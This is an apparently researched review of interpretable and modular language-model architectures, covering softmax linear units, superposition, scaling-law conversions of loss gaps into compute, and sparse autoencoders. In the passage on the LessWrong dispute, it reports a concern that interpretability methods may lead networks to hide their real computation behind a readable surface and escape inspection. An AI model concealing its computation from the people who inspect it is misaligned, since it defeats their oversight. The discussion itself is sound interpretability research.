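# Interpretable and modular language-model architectures: what they cost and why mainstream transformers did not adopt them

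## What these designs try to change, and how their cost is measured

Nearly every large language model is a transformer, a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Its developers can inspect every number inside it but mostly cannot say what a given part does. Since 2022, some researchers have tried to address this by changing the model's architecture or training instead of analysing a finished model. They design the model so that people can understand its parts, or so that a developer can remove a part and lose only what that part held.

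The earliest of these proposals, softmax linear units, replaced one function inside the network. The latest, from 2026, add removable modules during training. The reported overhead ranges from about zero to roughly a thousand times the training compute of an ordinary model. As far as the public record shows, no developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time, trained at the largest scale) has adopted any of them for these purposes. Whether overhead explains the lack of adoption depends partly on how the standard design works and partly on the units researchers use to report it, which are easy to misread.

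### Inside a transformer block

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation as a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's vector. Each layer computes something from the current sum and adds the result back. A final matrix then turns the sum into a score for every possible next token.

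Each block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer has parallel units called heads, which copy information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into that of the current one. The MLP layer works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a fixed activation function to that list, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. One simple activation function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone.

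An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The parameter counts in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) imply that the MLP layers of such a model hold two thirds of the weights (parameters, the numbers that training adjusts) in its blocks. Such a model with 48 blocks and a 1,600-dimensional residual stream has about 1.5 billion weights in its blocks and just over 300,000 neurons.

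Researchers look for meaning in MLP neurons because the activation function acts along the neurons' own axes, so rotating the layer's activations would generally change the model's outputs. By contrast, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything, because rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices around it to match would leave every output the same.

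Pretraining is the long first phase of training, in which the network predicts the next token over a huge body of text and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over all tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2.00 nats means the model gives the right token a probability of about 13.5% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 2.02 means about 13.3%.

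### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A model would be tedious but straightforward to interpret if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some neurons come close, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the input. A feature is a property such as "this text is in French". *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws, and reports that polysemanticity is especially severe in language models.

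The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons.

A network may have three features to store but only two dimensions to store them in. Two arrows at right angles would hold two features perfectly but leave no room for the third. The network can instead use three arrows of length 1 that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). It stores a feature by adding that feature's arrow, and reads it back by taking the dot product of the stored point with the same arrow. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are interference, but they are negative, so a ReLU turns them into zero and the result is exactly right.

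The readings become inaccurate when features are present together. If the first two are present, the readings after the ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features are recovered at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement is therefore better than dropping the third feature only if features are sparse, that is, rarely present. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the average squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for dropping the third feature. If each is present half the time, the arrangement does worse, with an error of 0.56 compared with 0.50.

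Networks learn arrangements of this kind without being designed to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress made-up features into a narrow layer and recover them with a ReLU. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest when features were nearly always present. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

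Both of the triangle's coordinates behave like polysemantic neurons, since the first changes for all three features and the second for two of them. Making each coordinate stand for one feature would require either dropping the third feature, which worsens predictions wherever it mattered, or widening the layer from two dimensions to three, which takes more compute to train and run. Superposition therefore predicts that making neurons readable will worsen predictions or require more compute. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports the same effect of dropping features in its own toy model, where the loss matches the total frequency of the omitted features when the remaining ones barely share dimensions. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) concludes that building networks out of single-meaning neurons may stay impractical until developers have orders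 of magnitude more compute.

This prediction is uncertain for two reasons. First, the triangle only stores features, whereas a real layer must also compute with them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that for some families of tasks, computing takes more width than storing the answers, so sharing may save less in a real layer than in the toy model. Second, features might fail to line up with neurons by accident, since the activation function encourages them to line up but does not force them to. In that case, a better design could line them up without a penalty. Elhage and colleagues admitted in the softmax linear unit paper that researchers often assumed superposition on little evidence, so measuring the penalty of a readable design also tests the hypothesis.

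### Readable parts and removable parts

The proposals pursue two aims that are easy to confuse. The first is a model whose parts a person can interpret. The second is a model from which a developer can remove a part by ablation, which means setting its weights or activations to zero or to a fixed average.

A module can be removable without being interpretable. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small extra MLP modules to each block, one for each sensitive subject such as virology, and switch a module off for users who should not have access to that subject. Their method controls which weights learn from which data but does not constrain how a module represents what it learns. A virology module could be full of polysemantic neurons and still be removed cleanly. Conversely, a neuron may have an obvious meaning, but switching it off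 changes little if other neurons carry the same knowledge.

The performance losses also have different causes. Superposition predicts a loss from giving each feature its own neuron, but gives much less reason to expect one from keeping virology apart from everything else. Separation can instead hurt performance by limiting what subjects share. If virology and ordinary medicine rely on the same features, a network that must keep them apart has to learn those features twice or do without them in one of the two subjects. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible by any method where subjects overlap heavily.

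### The measures of a competitiveness penalty

Making a model readable is trivial if it doesn't have to perform well. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could replace any neural network with a linear regression, which is easy to read but predicts very badly. The interesting quantity is the competitiveness penalty, which is how much worse a design is than a standard model in quality, training compute, speed or serving cost. Researchers report it in several units.

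The most direct measure is the loss gap, the difference in cross-entropy between the new design and a standard model trained on the same text. Equivalent model size expresses this gap as the size of the standard model that would reach the same loss. Suppose a standard model reaches a loss of 2.3 with 1 billion parameters and 2.1 with 2 billion. A new design that reaches 2.1 with 1 billion parameters has an equivalent size of 2 billion, twice its actual size. If it needed 2 billion parameters to reach 2.3, its equivalent size would be 1 billion, half its actual size.

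The compute penalty is the extra training compute a design needs to reach the loss of a standard model. Roland and colleagues use a related number, the compute ratio. They record the standard model's loss about a hundred times during training and fit a smooth curve to those points. The compute ratio is the training step at which the curve reaches the new design's final loss, divided by the step at which it reaches the standard model's final loss. A ratio of 0.8 means the design's final loss equals the standard model's loss after 80% of its training. For a subject the developer wants to remove, the ideal ratio is 0, so the same ratio measures both how far the design falls behind on the subjects it keeps and how well it removes the others.

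A compute ratio of 0.8 suggests a compute penalty of about 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25), but the two measures usually have different baselines. The ratio compares a design with one standard model partway through one training run, while penalty estimates from scaling laws usually compare it with a series of standard models, each of the best size for its compute budget.

Compute is measured in arithmetic operations, but hardware performs some kinds of operation much faster than others, so training speed has to be measured separately. If a design needs 22% more operations and each takes 10% longer, training takes about 34% longer.

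Serving, or running a finished model for users, adds two more counts. The number of parameters the model holds determines how much memory it occupies. The number it uses on each token determines how much computation that token takes, which Kaplan and colleagues estimate at roughly two operations per parameter. The two counts are the same in a dense model, where nearly all weights are nonzero and every token uses all of them, but they differ when a model can skip some of its sections.

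### Converting a loss gap into compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, with model size well matched to the budget, loss L falls with training compute C as a power law:

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

If a new design finishes with a loss of 2.02 nats, 1% above the standard model's 2.00, its developers need about 22% more compute to close the gap. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, reducing loss by a factor of 1.01 requires raising compute by a factor of 1.01^(1/0.05) = 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22.

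Because the exponent is small, a loss gap that looks minor can correspond to a large difference in compute. Under this law, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and a thousandfold increase lowers it by 29%. A design could waste half of its compute and have a loss only 3.5% higher. The figure is different when the same gap is measured as equivalent model size, because loss falls a little faster with parameters than with compute (the exponent is 0.076 for models trained close to their limit). A 1% gap in loss then corresponds to about 14% more parameters. In the softmax linear unit experiments, a 5% difference in equivalent model size corresponded to a loss difference of roughly 0.01 nats.

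The 22% depends on the law, though. Loss cannot fall to zero, since nobody can predict text perfectly, and many researchers therefore fit a curve with a floor, written out in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) as

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

where L∞ is the floor and A and α are fitted constants. The power law now applies only to the loss above the floor, and the exponent comes out larger. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving the floor out can understate exponents by more than a factor of two. The best-known fits with a floor come from the 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model, with exponents of 0.155 to 0.178, against 0.057 in one version of Kaplan's law. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) roughly closes that gap by adjusting for what each study counted as compute, for the smaller scale of Kaplan's models and for the form of the equation.

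A larger exponent sounds like good news for an unusual design, but the floor works against it. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) refits the Chinchilla data with an exponent of 1/6 and a floor of 1.76 nats. At a loss of 2.00, only 0.24 nats lie above that floor. A gap of 0.02 nats is then 8% of what remains to be gained, and closing it takes (0.26/0.24)^6, or about 1.62 times the compute. For comparison, *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.044 for its own training runs when it fits no floor. These laws give the following answers for the same 1% gap, on the assumption that the new design improves with compute along a curve of the same shape:

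| Scaling law | Loss of the standard model | Extra compute to close a 1% gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues: exponent 0.050, no floor | any | 22% |
| *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*: exponent 0.044, no floor | any | 25% |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*: exponent 1/6, floor 1.76 | 2.50 nats | 22% |
| the same | 2.00 nats | 62% |
| the same | 1.90 nats | 115% |

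If a scaling law includes a floor, a level of loss that no amount of compute can get below, then closing the same percentage gap in loss takes a larger proportional increase in compute as models improve. A penalty that looks tolerable in a small experiment could therefore be worse at the frontier. None of these laws is guaranteed to hold outside the range it was fitted on, so any conversion from loss to compute for a frontier model is an extrapolation.

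Equal loss does not prove equal ability, because the loss is an average over every token. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each sensitive subject, so each subject made up about 0.25% of the data. If a model's loss on one of those subjects rose by one nat, its average loss over a similar mix of text would rise by about 0.0025 nats. Elhage and colleagues regarded gaps four times that size as probably noise. They also tested particular skills separately. At nearly equal loss, their softmax linear unit models seemed better at arithmetic, while the standard models seemed better at trivia questions. Roland and colleagues used only cross-entropy, which they list as a limitation.

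## 2022: Softmax linear units

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published the earliest of these designs in June 2022. Its researchers had already reverse-engineered very small transformers that contained only attention layers. They had made little progress with MLP layers, where so many neurons were polysemantic, and almost none with the first MLP layer of any model. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that, unlike most reverse engineers, they could choose the design of the system they were studying, so they looked for one that would be easier to reverse-engineer. They tried a small change, replacing the activation function in the MLP layers with a new one called the softmax linear unit (SoLU).

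### How SoLU favours single neurons

Many transformers of the time used an activation function called GeLU, which is very close to x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so GeLU passes large positive inputs almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. GeLU treats each neuron separately, so a neuron with an input of 1 has an output of about 0.85, whatever the inputs of the other neurons.

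SoLU replaces the sigmoid with the softmax, which depends on the whole layer at once:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x), where softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ)

The softmax gives each neuron a positive share, and the shares add up to 1. Each share is proportional to the exponential of the neuron's input, so the neurons with the largest inputs get most of the total. Each neuron's output is its input multiplied by its share.

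Suppose a layer has four neurons with inputs (4, 1, 4, 1). Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e¹ about 2.7, the four exponentials sum to about 114.6. Each large input gets a share of 0.476 and each small one a share of 0.024. Multiplying each input by its share gives outputs of about (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02), which the paper rounds to (2, 0, 2, 0). The ratio of large to small values rises from 4 in the inputs to about 80 in the outputs.

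With inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1), each neuron gets a share of 1/4 and the outputs are (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). With inputs of (4, 0, 0, 0), the first neuron gets almost the whole share and outputs about 3.8. A feature that has a neuron to itself passes through nearly intact, while a feature spread evenly over many neurons shrinks. The team hoped that training would lead the model to give features their own neurons.

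### The first penalty and the LayerNorm repair

This change alone seemed to make the neurons much easier to interpret, but performance fell sharply, which is the kind of loss that superposition predicts. The SoLU models did about as well as standard models 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Under the Kaplan scaling law without a loss floor, closing that gap would take roughly 1.7 to 2.9 times the training compute.

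The team then added one more operation after the SoLU, called layer normalisation or LayerNorm, and the penalty disappeared. Transformers already used LayerNorm elsewhere in each block. It takes a list of numbers, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. Shleifer, Weston and Ott (2021), in *NormFormer*, give the formula as

LayerNorm(x) = γ · (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε) + β

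where training sets γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

LayerNorm is invariant to scale. Multiplying every number in the list by the same positive number α also multiplies the mean and standard deviation by α, so α cancels (apart from the effect of ε). A list of very small numbers therefore gives the same output as a list of large numbers in the same proportions.

This matters for SoLU because the softmax divides every neuron's output by the same sum. LayerNorm cancels that division:

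LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x · e^x)

Dividing by the sum shrinks a spread-out feature, but it no longer affects the model's predictions. It affects only the neuron activations, which the team read before the LayerNorm. The paper mentions that one could, in principle, train a model with x · e^x and switch to SoLU afterwards.

The following example has eight neurons. One feature uses only the last neuron, and the other uses the first four equally. Both input vectors have length 4, γ is 1, and β is 0.

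| Features present | Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-neuron feature | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3.55 on the last neuron, 0 on the rest | 2.65 on the last neuron, −0.38 on the rest |
| Spread-out feature | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44 on the first four, 0 on the rest | 1.00 on the first four, −1.00 on the rest |
| Both | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.17 on the first four, 2.51 on the last, 0 on the rest | −0.29 on the first four, 2.63 on the last, −0.50 on the rest |

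SoLU makes the spread-out feature about four times weaker than the single-neuron one (a vector of length 0.88 against 3.55). LayerNorm then gives both vectors a length of 2.83, so the spread-out feature is as strong as the single-neuron one when it occurs alone. When both occur together, the gap between the first four neurons and the idle ones is only 0.21, compared with 2.00 when the spread-out feature occurs alone.

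Elhage and colleagues suspected that real models contained two tiers of features like these. Features with their own neurons would dominate whenever they were active, and the rest would have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron was active.

### Performance up to 50 billion parameters

The team wanted to match the performance of standard models because the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company that adopted a less efficient design would have to spend millions more to get a model that was no better. The team thought this would be a "tough sell" even if the gain in interpretability were dramatic.

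To test the repaired design, the researchers trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, at sizes from about 10 million to about 50 billion parameters. Each pair was roughly four times the size of the last. The equivalent size of the SoLU models was always between 0.95 and 1.05 times their actual size, and was 1.01 times at 50 billion parameters. The gap in loss was usually within 0.01 nats, on losses of 1.6 to 3 nats. The researchers saw a possible trend in SoLU's favour at large sizes, but they thought it was more likely noise.

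"Softmax Linear Units" also compares SoLU and standard models on seven sets of tasks, including science questions, common-sense completions and the broad exam benchmark MMLU. The SoLU models did better at arithmetic and the standard models at trivia, but results were otherwise similar, with neither design consistently ahead. With efficient softmax code, SoLU slowed training by less than 1%.

The comparison may have slightly understated SoLU's performance, because the researchers took the training settings from earlier work on standard models and never tuned them for SoLU. It may also have overstated SoLU's performance, because the SoLU models had an extra LayerNorm that the standard models lacked. Shleifer and colleagues had added a LayerNorm in the same place to ordinary GeLU models, along with several other changes. Removing only that LayerNorm from a model with 125 million parameters raised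 the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) from 15.88 to 16.14.

That difference is about 0.016 nats, which is larger than most of the gaps between SoLU and its baseline. It is equivalent to about 8% of model size by the SoLU paper's conversion. If the same LayerNorm would have improved Anthropic's standard models as much, SoLU had a small penalty that the comparison did not show. This is speculative, since the figure comes from one small model. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm and without SoLU, but reported only how readable its neurons were.

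The speed figure may also depend on model size and code quality. Shleifer and colleagues found that their extra normalisation slowed each training step by 6% in a model with 125 million parameters and by 2% in one with 2.7 billion.

An independent experiment suggests a difference that the task scores did not show. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) connected the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a linear layer, and trained only that linear layer. If the early layers supply the information that the later layers use, the combined model should still predict well.

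Brown and colleagues did this with small public SoLU and GeLU models of 9.4 and 13 million parameters. At every layer they tried, the loss was higher when SoLU layers fed into GeLU layers than the other way round. Difficulty in training the connecting layer doesn't seem to explain this, because joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself. They conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a hidden layer can hold. They warn that the result might not carry over to larger models, since the ones they used were thousands of times smaller than Anthropic's largest.

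### The blinded neuron study

Confirming what a single neuron does can take weeks, so Elhage and colleagues used a quick test. They showed an evaluator about 20 passages on which a neuron fired strongly, with the firing highlighted in shades of red. The evaluator had one to two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", that explained at least 80% of the strongest firings, and marked the neuron as interpretable if they found one.

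The evaluators were among the paper's authors. To keep them from favouring their own design, the team mixed the neurons at random and hid which model each came from. The team sampled 660 neurons, with 60 from the SoLU model and 60 from the standard model at each of five sizes, plus 60 from the 16-layer model that had only the LayerNorm.

| Model | Neurons judged interpretable |
|---|---|
| Standard, 1 to 40 layers | about 35% |
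| SoLU with LayerNorm, 1 to 40 layers | about 60% |
| Standard, 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% |
| SoLU with LayerNorm, 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 42% |

The gain was consistent across the four model sizes up to 40 layers, and it is hard to attribute to chance because those sizes together supplied 240 neurons of each kind. Some of the gain came from the LayerNorm, since the model with only the LayerNorm scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models. All three evaluators marked about 60% of the SoLU models' neurons as interpretable, but for the standard models one marked about 20% and the other two about 40%. The stricter evaluator seemed less willing to ignore weak activations.

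The gain nearly vanished in the largest model, which is the paper's most discouraging result for a proposal aimed at frontier models. The difference between 33% and 42% is five neurons out of 60, and that sample is too small to tell a small improvement from none. The researchers described the change as a sharp transition around 50 billion parameters, since the gain still looked very strong at 12 billion. They suggested that larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which people can't recognise in two minutes. In that case the neurons would still be interpretable, but interpreting them would take longer. They also allowed that something about deep models or their training might weaken SoLU's effect.

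The smaller models did give the team a much better view of MLP layers. In early layers they found neurons that assemble words from tokens, such as one that fires on the "ing" of "Trending". Three others respond to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. One neuron in a middle layer fires on numbers only when they are counts of people. Late layers often split words back into tokens for output.

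The team could check some interpretations more directly in a one-layer model, because each neuron there has a simple linear effect on the scores of possible next tokens. One neuron appeared to fire on base64, which encodes data as strings of mixed letters and digits. As expected, it raised the scores of tokens that look like random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words.

Other researchers later used small SoLU models to test interpretability methods. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a public six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer to test an automatic method for describing what makes a neuron fire. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) still calls SoLU transformers uncommon and notes that the *Neuron to Graph* method fails on the more complex neurons in later layers.

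### Hidden features and the later caveat

Elhage and colleagues measured neuron activations before the LayerNorm, but the rest of the model uses them after it, so they compared the activations at both points. They collected examples on which a neuron fired weakly as well as strongly, and checked whether the text fitted the neuron's apparent meaning.

One author studied a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after, so his expectations could have influenced the sorting, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an illusion. They got the same impression from a variety of other neurons.

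One would expect this if the model stored further features in patterns of weak activation and the LayerNorm then amplified them. The researchers called SoLU a double-edged sword. It made some features easy to read, but the remaining features were probably essential to performance and arguably harder to study than in a standard model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could mistakenly think they had understood everything.

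"Softmax Linear Units" also presents the result as the first real evidence for superposition, though it calls that evidence circumstantial. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed the sharing of neurons between features, and recovered when the LayerNorm allowed it again. Another possible explanation is that SoLU's outputs may be too small to train well, which is why the LayerNorm was added in the first place. If a layer has 6,400 neurons with similar inputs, the softmax multiplies each of them by about 1/6,400 whether or not the network uses superposition, and the LayerNorm would correct that too.

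The general benefit of an extra LayerNorm looks too small to explain the recovery. By the paper's conversion, a 30–50% reduction in equivalent size corresponds to about 0.07 to 0.14 nats, several times the 0.016 nats that Shleifer and colleagues measured in an ordinary model. But that comparison doesn't rule out a scale problem specific to SoLU. Elhage and colleagues do not report a useful control for this, which would be to multiply SoLU's outputs by a fixed constant, making them larger without amplifying spread-out features relative to the others.

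After publication, the researchers added a caveat that weakens the main result. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning when it fires strongly would usually have one meaning in general. Further experiments made them less optimistic, particularly for models designed to have clear strong activations. They concluded that judging neurons by their strong activations was probably not a good guide for designing models whose neurons each have one meaning. The improvement from 35% to 60% is therefore best read as describing each neuron's strongest activations.

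Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) looked at the full range of activations in their follow-up, *Towards Monosemanticity*. They left the transformer's design unchanged and trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a few readable features.

This problem is common in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), warns that researchers often show that their explanations are understandable but pay less attention to whether they match the model's mechanism. It also proposes a separate test of completeness, meaning how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. The neuron study did not measure completeness, and the hidden features suggest that SoLU would have done poorly.

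Elhage and colleagues noted that a model such as GPT-3 has millions of neurons, and that describing each one, even if all of them were interpretable, would not amount to understanding the whole model.

### The dispute over whether interpretability is free

The paper led to an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, about whether readable models must perform worse. The post *Interpretability isn't Free* argues that they probably must. It starts from superposition and adds that sharing neurons is probably useful, since training puts heavy pressure on a network to make the best use of every neuron. For a given size and architecture, a more interpretable network should therefore perform worse.

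The author considers two ways to deal with neurons that several concepts share. A developer could keep the shared neurons and untangle the concepts, but the author expects this to require a larger model, possibly an exponentially larger one, and knew of no method for doing it. Or the developer could add neurons until every concept has its own. The author doesn't think this would work either, because the number of useful concepts has no natural limit, and training can always divide them more finely to reduce the loss a little more. The author presents this reasoning as an intuitive model and isn't confident in the conclusion.

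The post quotes a response to the SoLU paper from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who found the hidden features extremely concerning: "The only thing more dangerous than an uninterpretable model is an 'interpretable' model." Gwern asked whether every interpretability method might reward a network for hiding its real computation behind a simple-looking surface, much as CycleGAN, an image-translation system, learned to hide information about the original picture in the translated one. He also worried that if researchers keep methods that make models readable at no loss of performance, they may be selecting methods too weak to detect the hidden computation.

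One commenter, however, suggested that interpretability might not hurt performance and might even improve it. Training can get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though better ones exist. Clear interfaces between a network's parts might help it escape such a solution and make it easier for the parts to work together.

The first SoLU result fits the post's argument well, since suppressing shared neurons hurt performance as much as making the model 30–50% smaller. The repaired models fit it only in part, because they matched the standard models' loss and, in models with up to 40 layers, more of their neurons had a clear meaning when firing strongly. The standard design was therefore less readable than it had to be for its performance. This is compatible with the post, whose argument is strongest against perfect interpretability. SoLU left about 40% of neurons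 without a clear meaning even by a generous test, and it probably hid many features.

Experiments on small artificial networks partly support the commenter. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 made-up features from 64 numbers. In networks with 1,024 neurons, changing only the learning rate (the size of each training step) greatly changed the number of single-meaning neurons but left the loss the same. In the most readable solution they describe, 503 features had one neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that responded mostly to them. Starting the neurons with a negative bias, a constant that keeps a neuron off until its input is large enough, could steer training towards such solutions. On a harder task, the more readable networks had a lower loss.

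However, these networks had twice as many neurons as features, so features rarely needed to share neurons. The post's argument concerns networks with more useful concepts than neurons, which its author expects to remain the case however many neurons a developer adds. Jermyn and colleagues found that adding neurons made networks more readable but took more compute. They tried to reduce the compute by making the networks sparse, but performance fell substantially. Even their most readable networks still had about 64 highly polysemantic neurons. They also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without a clear result.

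Gwern's concern fits what happened with SoLU well. The team kept the LayerNorm because it restored performance, and they rated only strong activations, so they missed the features that the LayerNorm was probably letting through. But a single design can't show that every method has this problem, and the models were not rewarded for looking interpretable. Gradient descent lowered the loss in whatever way the architecture allowed. There is also no evidence that the hidden features did anything dangerous. They were hidden only in the SoLU activations, and Elhage and colleagues found signs of them one step later in the same layer.

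## 2022–2024: The turn to analysing ordinary models

Just over a year after the SoLU paper, Anthropic's interpretability researchers had stopped trying to design a more readable transformer and were training sparse autoencoders on ordinary ones. Cost was part of the reason. They also came to believe that removing superposition, which they had expected to be possible but expensive, would not make a model's neurons readable.

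### When superposition pays

Superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions, helps only when the features are rare enough. For example, a model can represent three rare features in two dimensions by arranging them in a triangle. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues also worked out how the benefit of superposition depends on a feature's importance.

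The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1. With a ReLU on each output, storing both works perfectly when only one feature is present, but when both are present they cancel and the network recovers neither.

Suppose each feature is either absent or at strength 1 and is present with probability p, independently of the other. Errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, where I is at most 1. Dropping the second feature then gives an average squared error of I·p, and sharing gives (1 + I)·p². Sharing is better when

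p < I / (1 + I)

If the two features are equally important, sharing works better when each is present less than half the time. If the second is only a tenth as important, that threshold falls to about 9%.

The best arrangement therefore switches abruptly at a threshold. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks over a range of feature importances and frequencies and found similarly sharp boundaries. They found this encouraging because it implied that a network could have no superposition under the right conditions. In their toy networks, penalising the size of the activations removed superposition but increased the loss.

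Language looked like a hard case because it has so many rare features. The researchers used themselves as an example, since language models contain information about people with a modest public profile, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens. If features that rare share neurons, superposition may make a model behave like a much larger one.

Features could also share neurons during computation. One small network had to compute the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When features were rare enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still computed their absolute values.

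The paper also points out that removing a little superposition should barely raise the loss, because training should settle at the amount where a small change in either direction has almost no effect. This would fit SoLU's result, a partial gain in readability with no measurable drop in performance, but it doesn't show how much removing the rest would hurt performance.

### The counterexample to sparse activations

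The team first tried to remove the rest by training for activation sparsity, so that few neurons were active on any one token. Bricken and colleagues recall in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they expected a large loss of performance but thought such models would be very useful for research even if they were too inefficient to deploy.

Researchers went as far as training models with one-hot activations, where only one neuron fires at a time. This rules out superposition, which needs combinations of neurons to tell features apart, but the neurons still did not become cleanly interpretable.

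Bricken and colleagues explain why with a toy example. In it, text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, that never occur together. Each is always followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off, so it can make only two predictions.

Suppose the neuron fires only on A. When it fires, the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and the loss is 0. When it doesn't fire, which is three quarters of the time, the best the model can do is give each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3, for a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. The average loss is about 0.82 nats.

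If the neuron instead fires on both A and B, the model splits its prediction equally between A's token and B's when the neuron is on, and between C's and D's when it is off. The right token always gets a probability of 1/2, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which makes the model with this polysemantic neuron better than the one with the monosemantic neuron.

Here the model cannot distinguish A from B at all, yet it has a lower loss. This differs from superposition in the triangle, where a network could still recover which feature was present.

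| The neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.39 nats | 0.75 |
| A only | 0.82 nats | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 nats | 0.50 |

This is because, in this example, the neuron lowers the cross-entropy loss by exactly the information its state carries about the next token. An on-off neuron carries the most information, 0.69 nats, when it fires half the time, compared with 0.56 nats when it fires a quarter of the time and 0.06 nats when it fires 1% of the time. A neuron reserved for one rare feature is nearly always off and carries very little information, so training can lower the loss by making it respond to unrelated features as well.

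By contrast, with the same four tokens as targets, squared error is 0.50 for both arrangements, because it then depends only on how many groups the model can distinguish. Bricken and colleagues add that squared error can even be lower for the single-meaning neuron when some features matter more than others. But developers train language models on cross-entropy, and the team concluded that no architectural change would produce a fully monosemantic language model, in which every neuron has a single meaning.

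That conclusion is stronger than the example alone can support. If the model had four one-hot neurons, each feature could have its own and the loss would be zero, so the problem arises only when features outnumber neurons. Language probably does have more features than a model has neurons, but nobody has counted them. The passage also gives no measurements from the one-hot models, so it is hard to judge how unreadable they were. Because the conclusion is qualified by the word "fully", it leaves room for partial improvements like SoLU's. The argument also doesn't directly address weight sparsity, which limits the connections between neurons instead of how many neurons fire.

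According to the superposition hypothesis, making neurons readable would greatly reduce a model's performance. The counterexample implied that a developer could accept that entire loss and still not get readable neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The alternative was to leave the model alone and look for its features afterwards. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder on activations recorded from the finished model. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths f, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

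f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of these directions, weighted by the feature strengths. With each direction fixed at length 1, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

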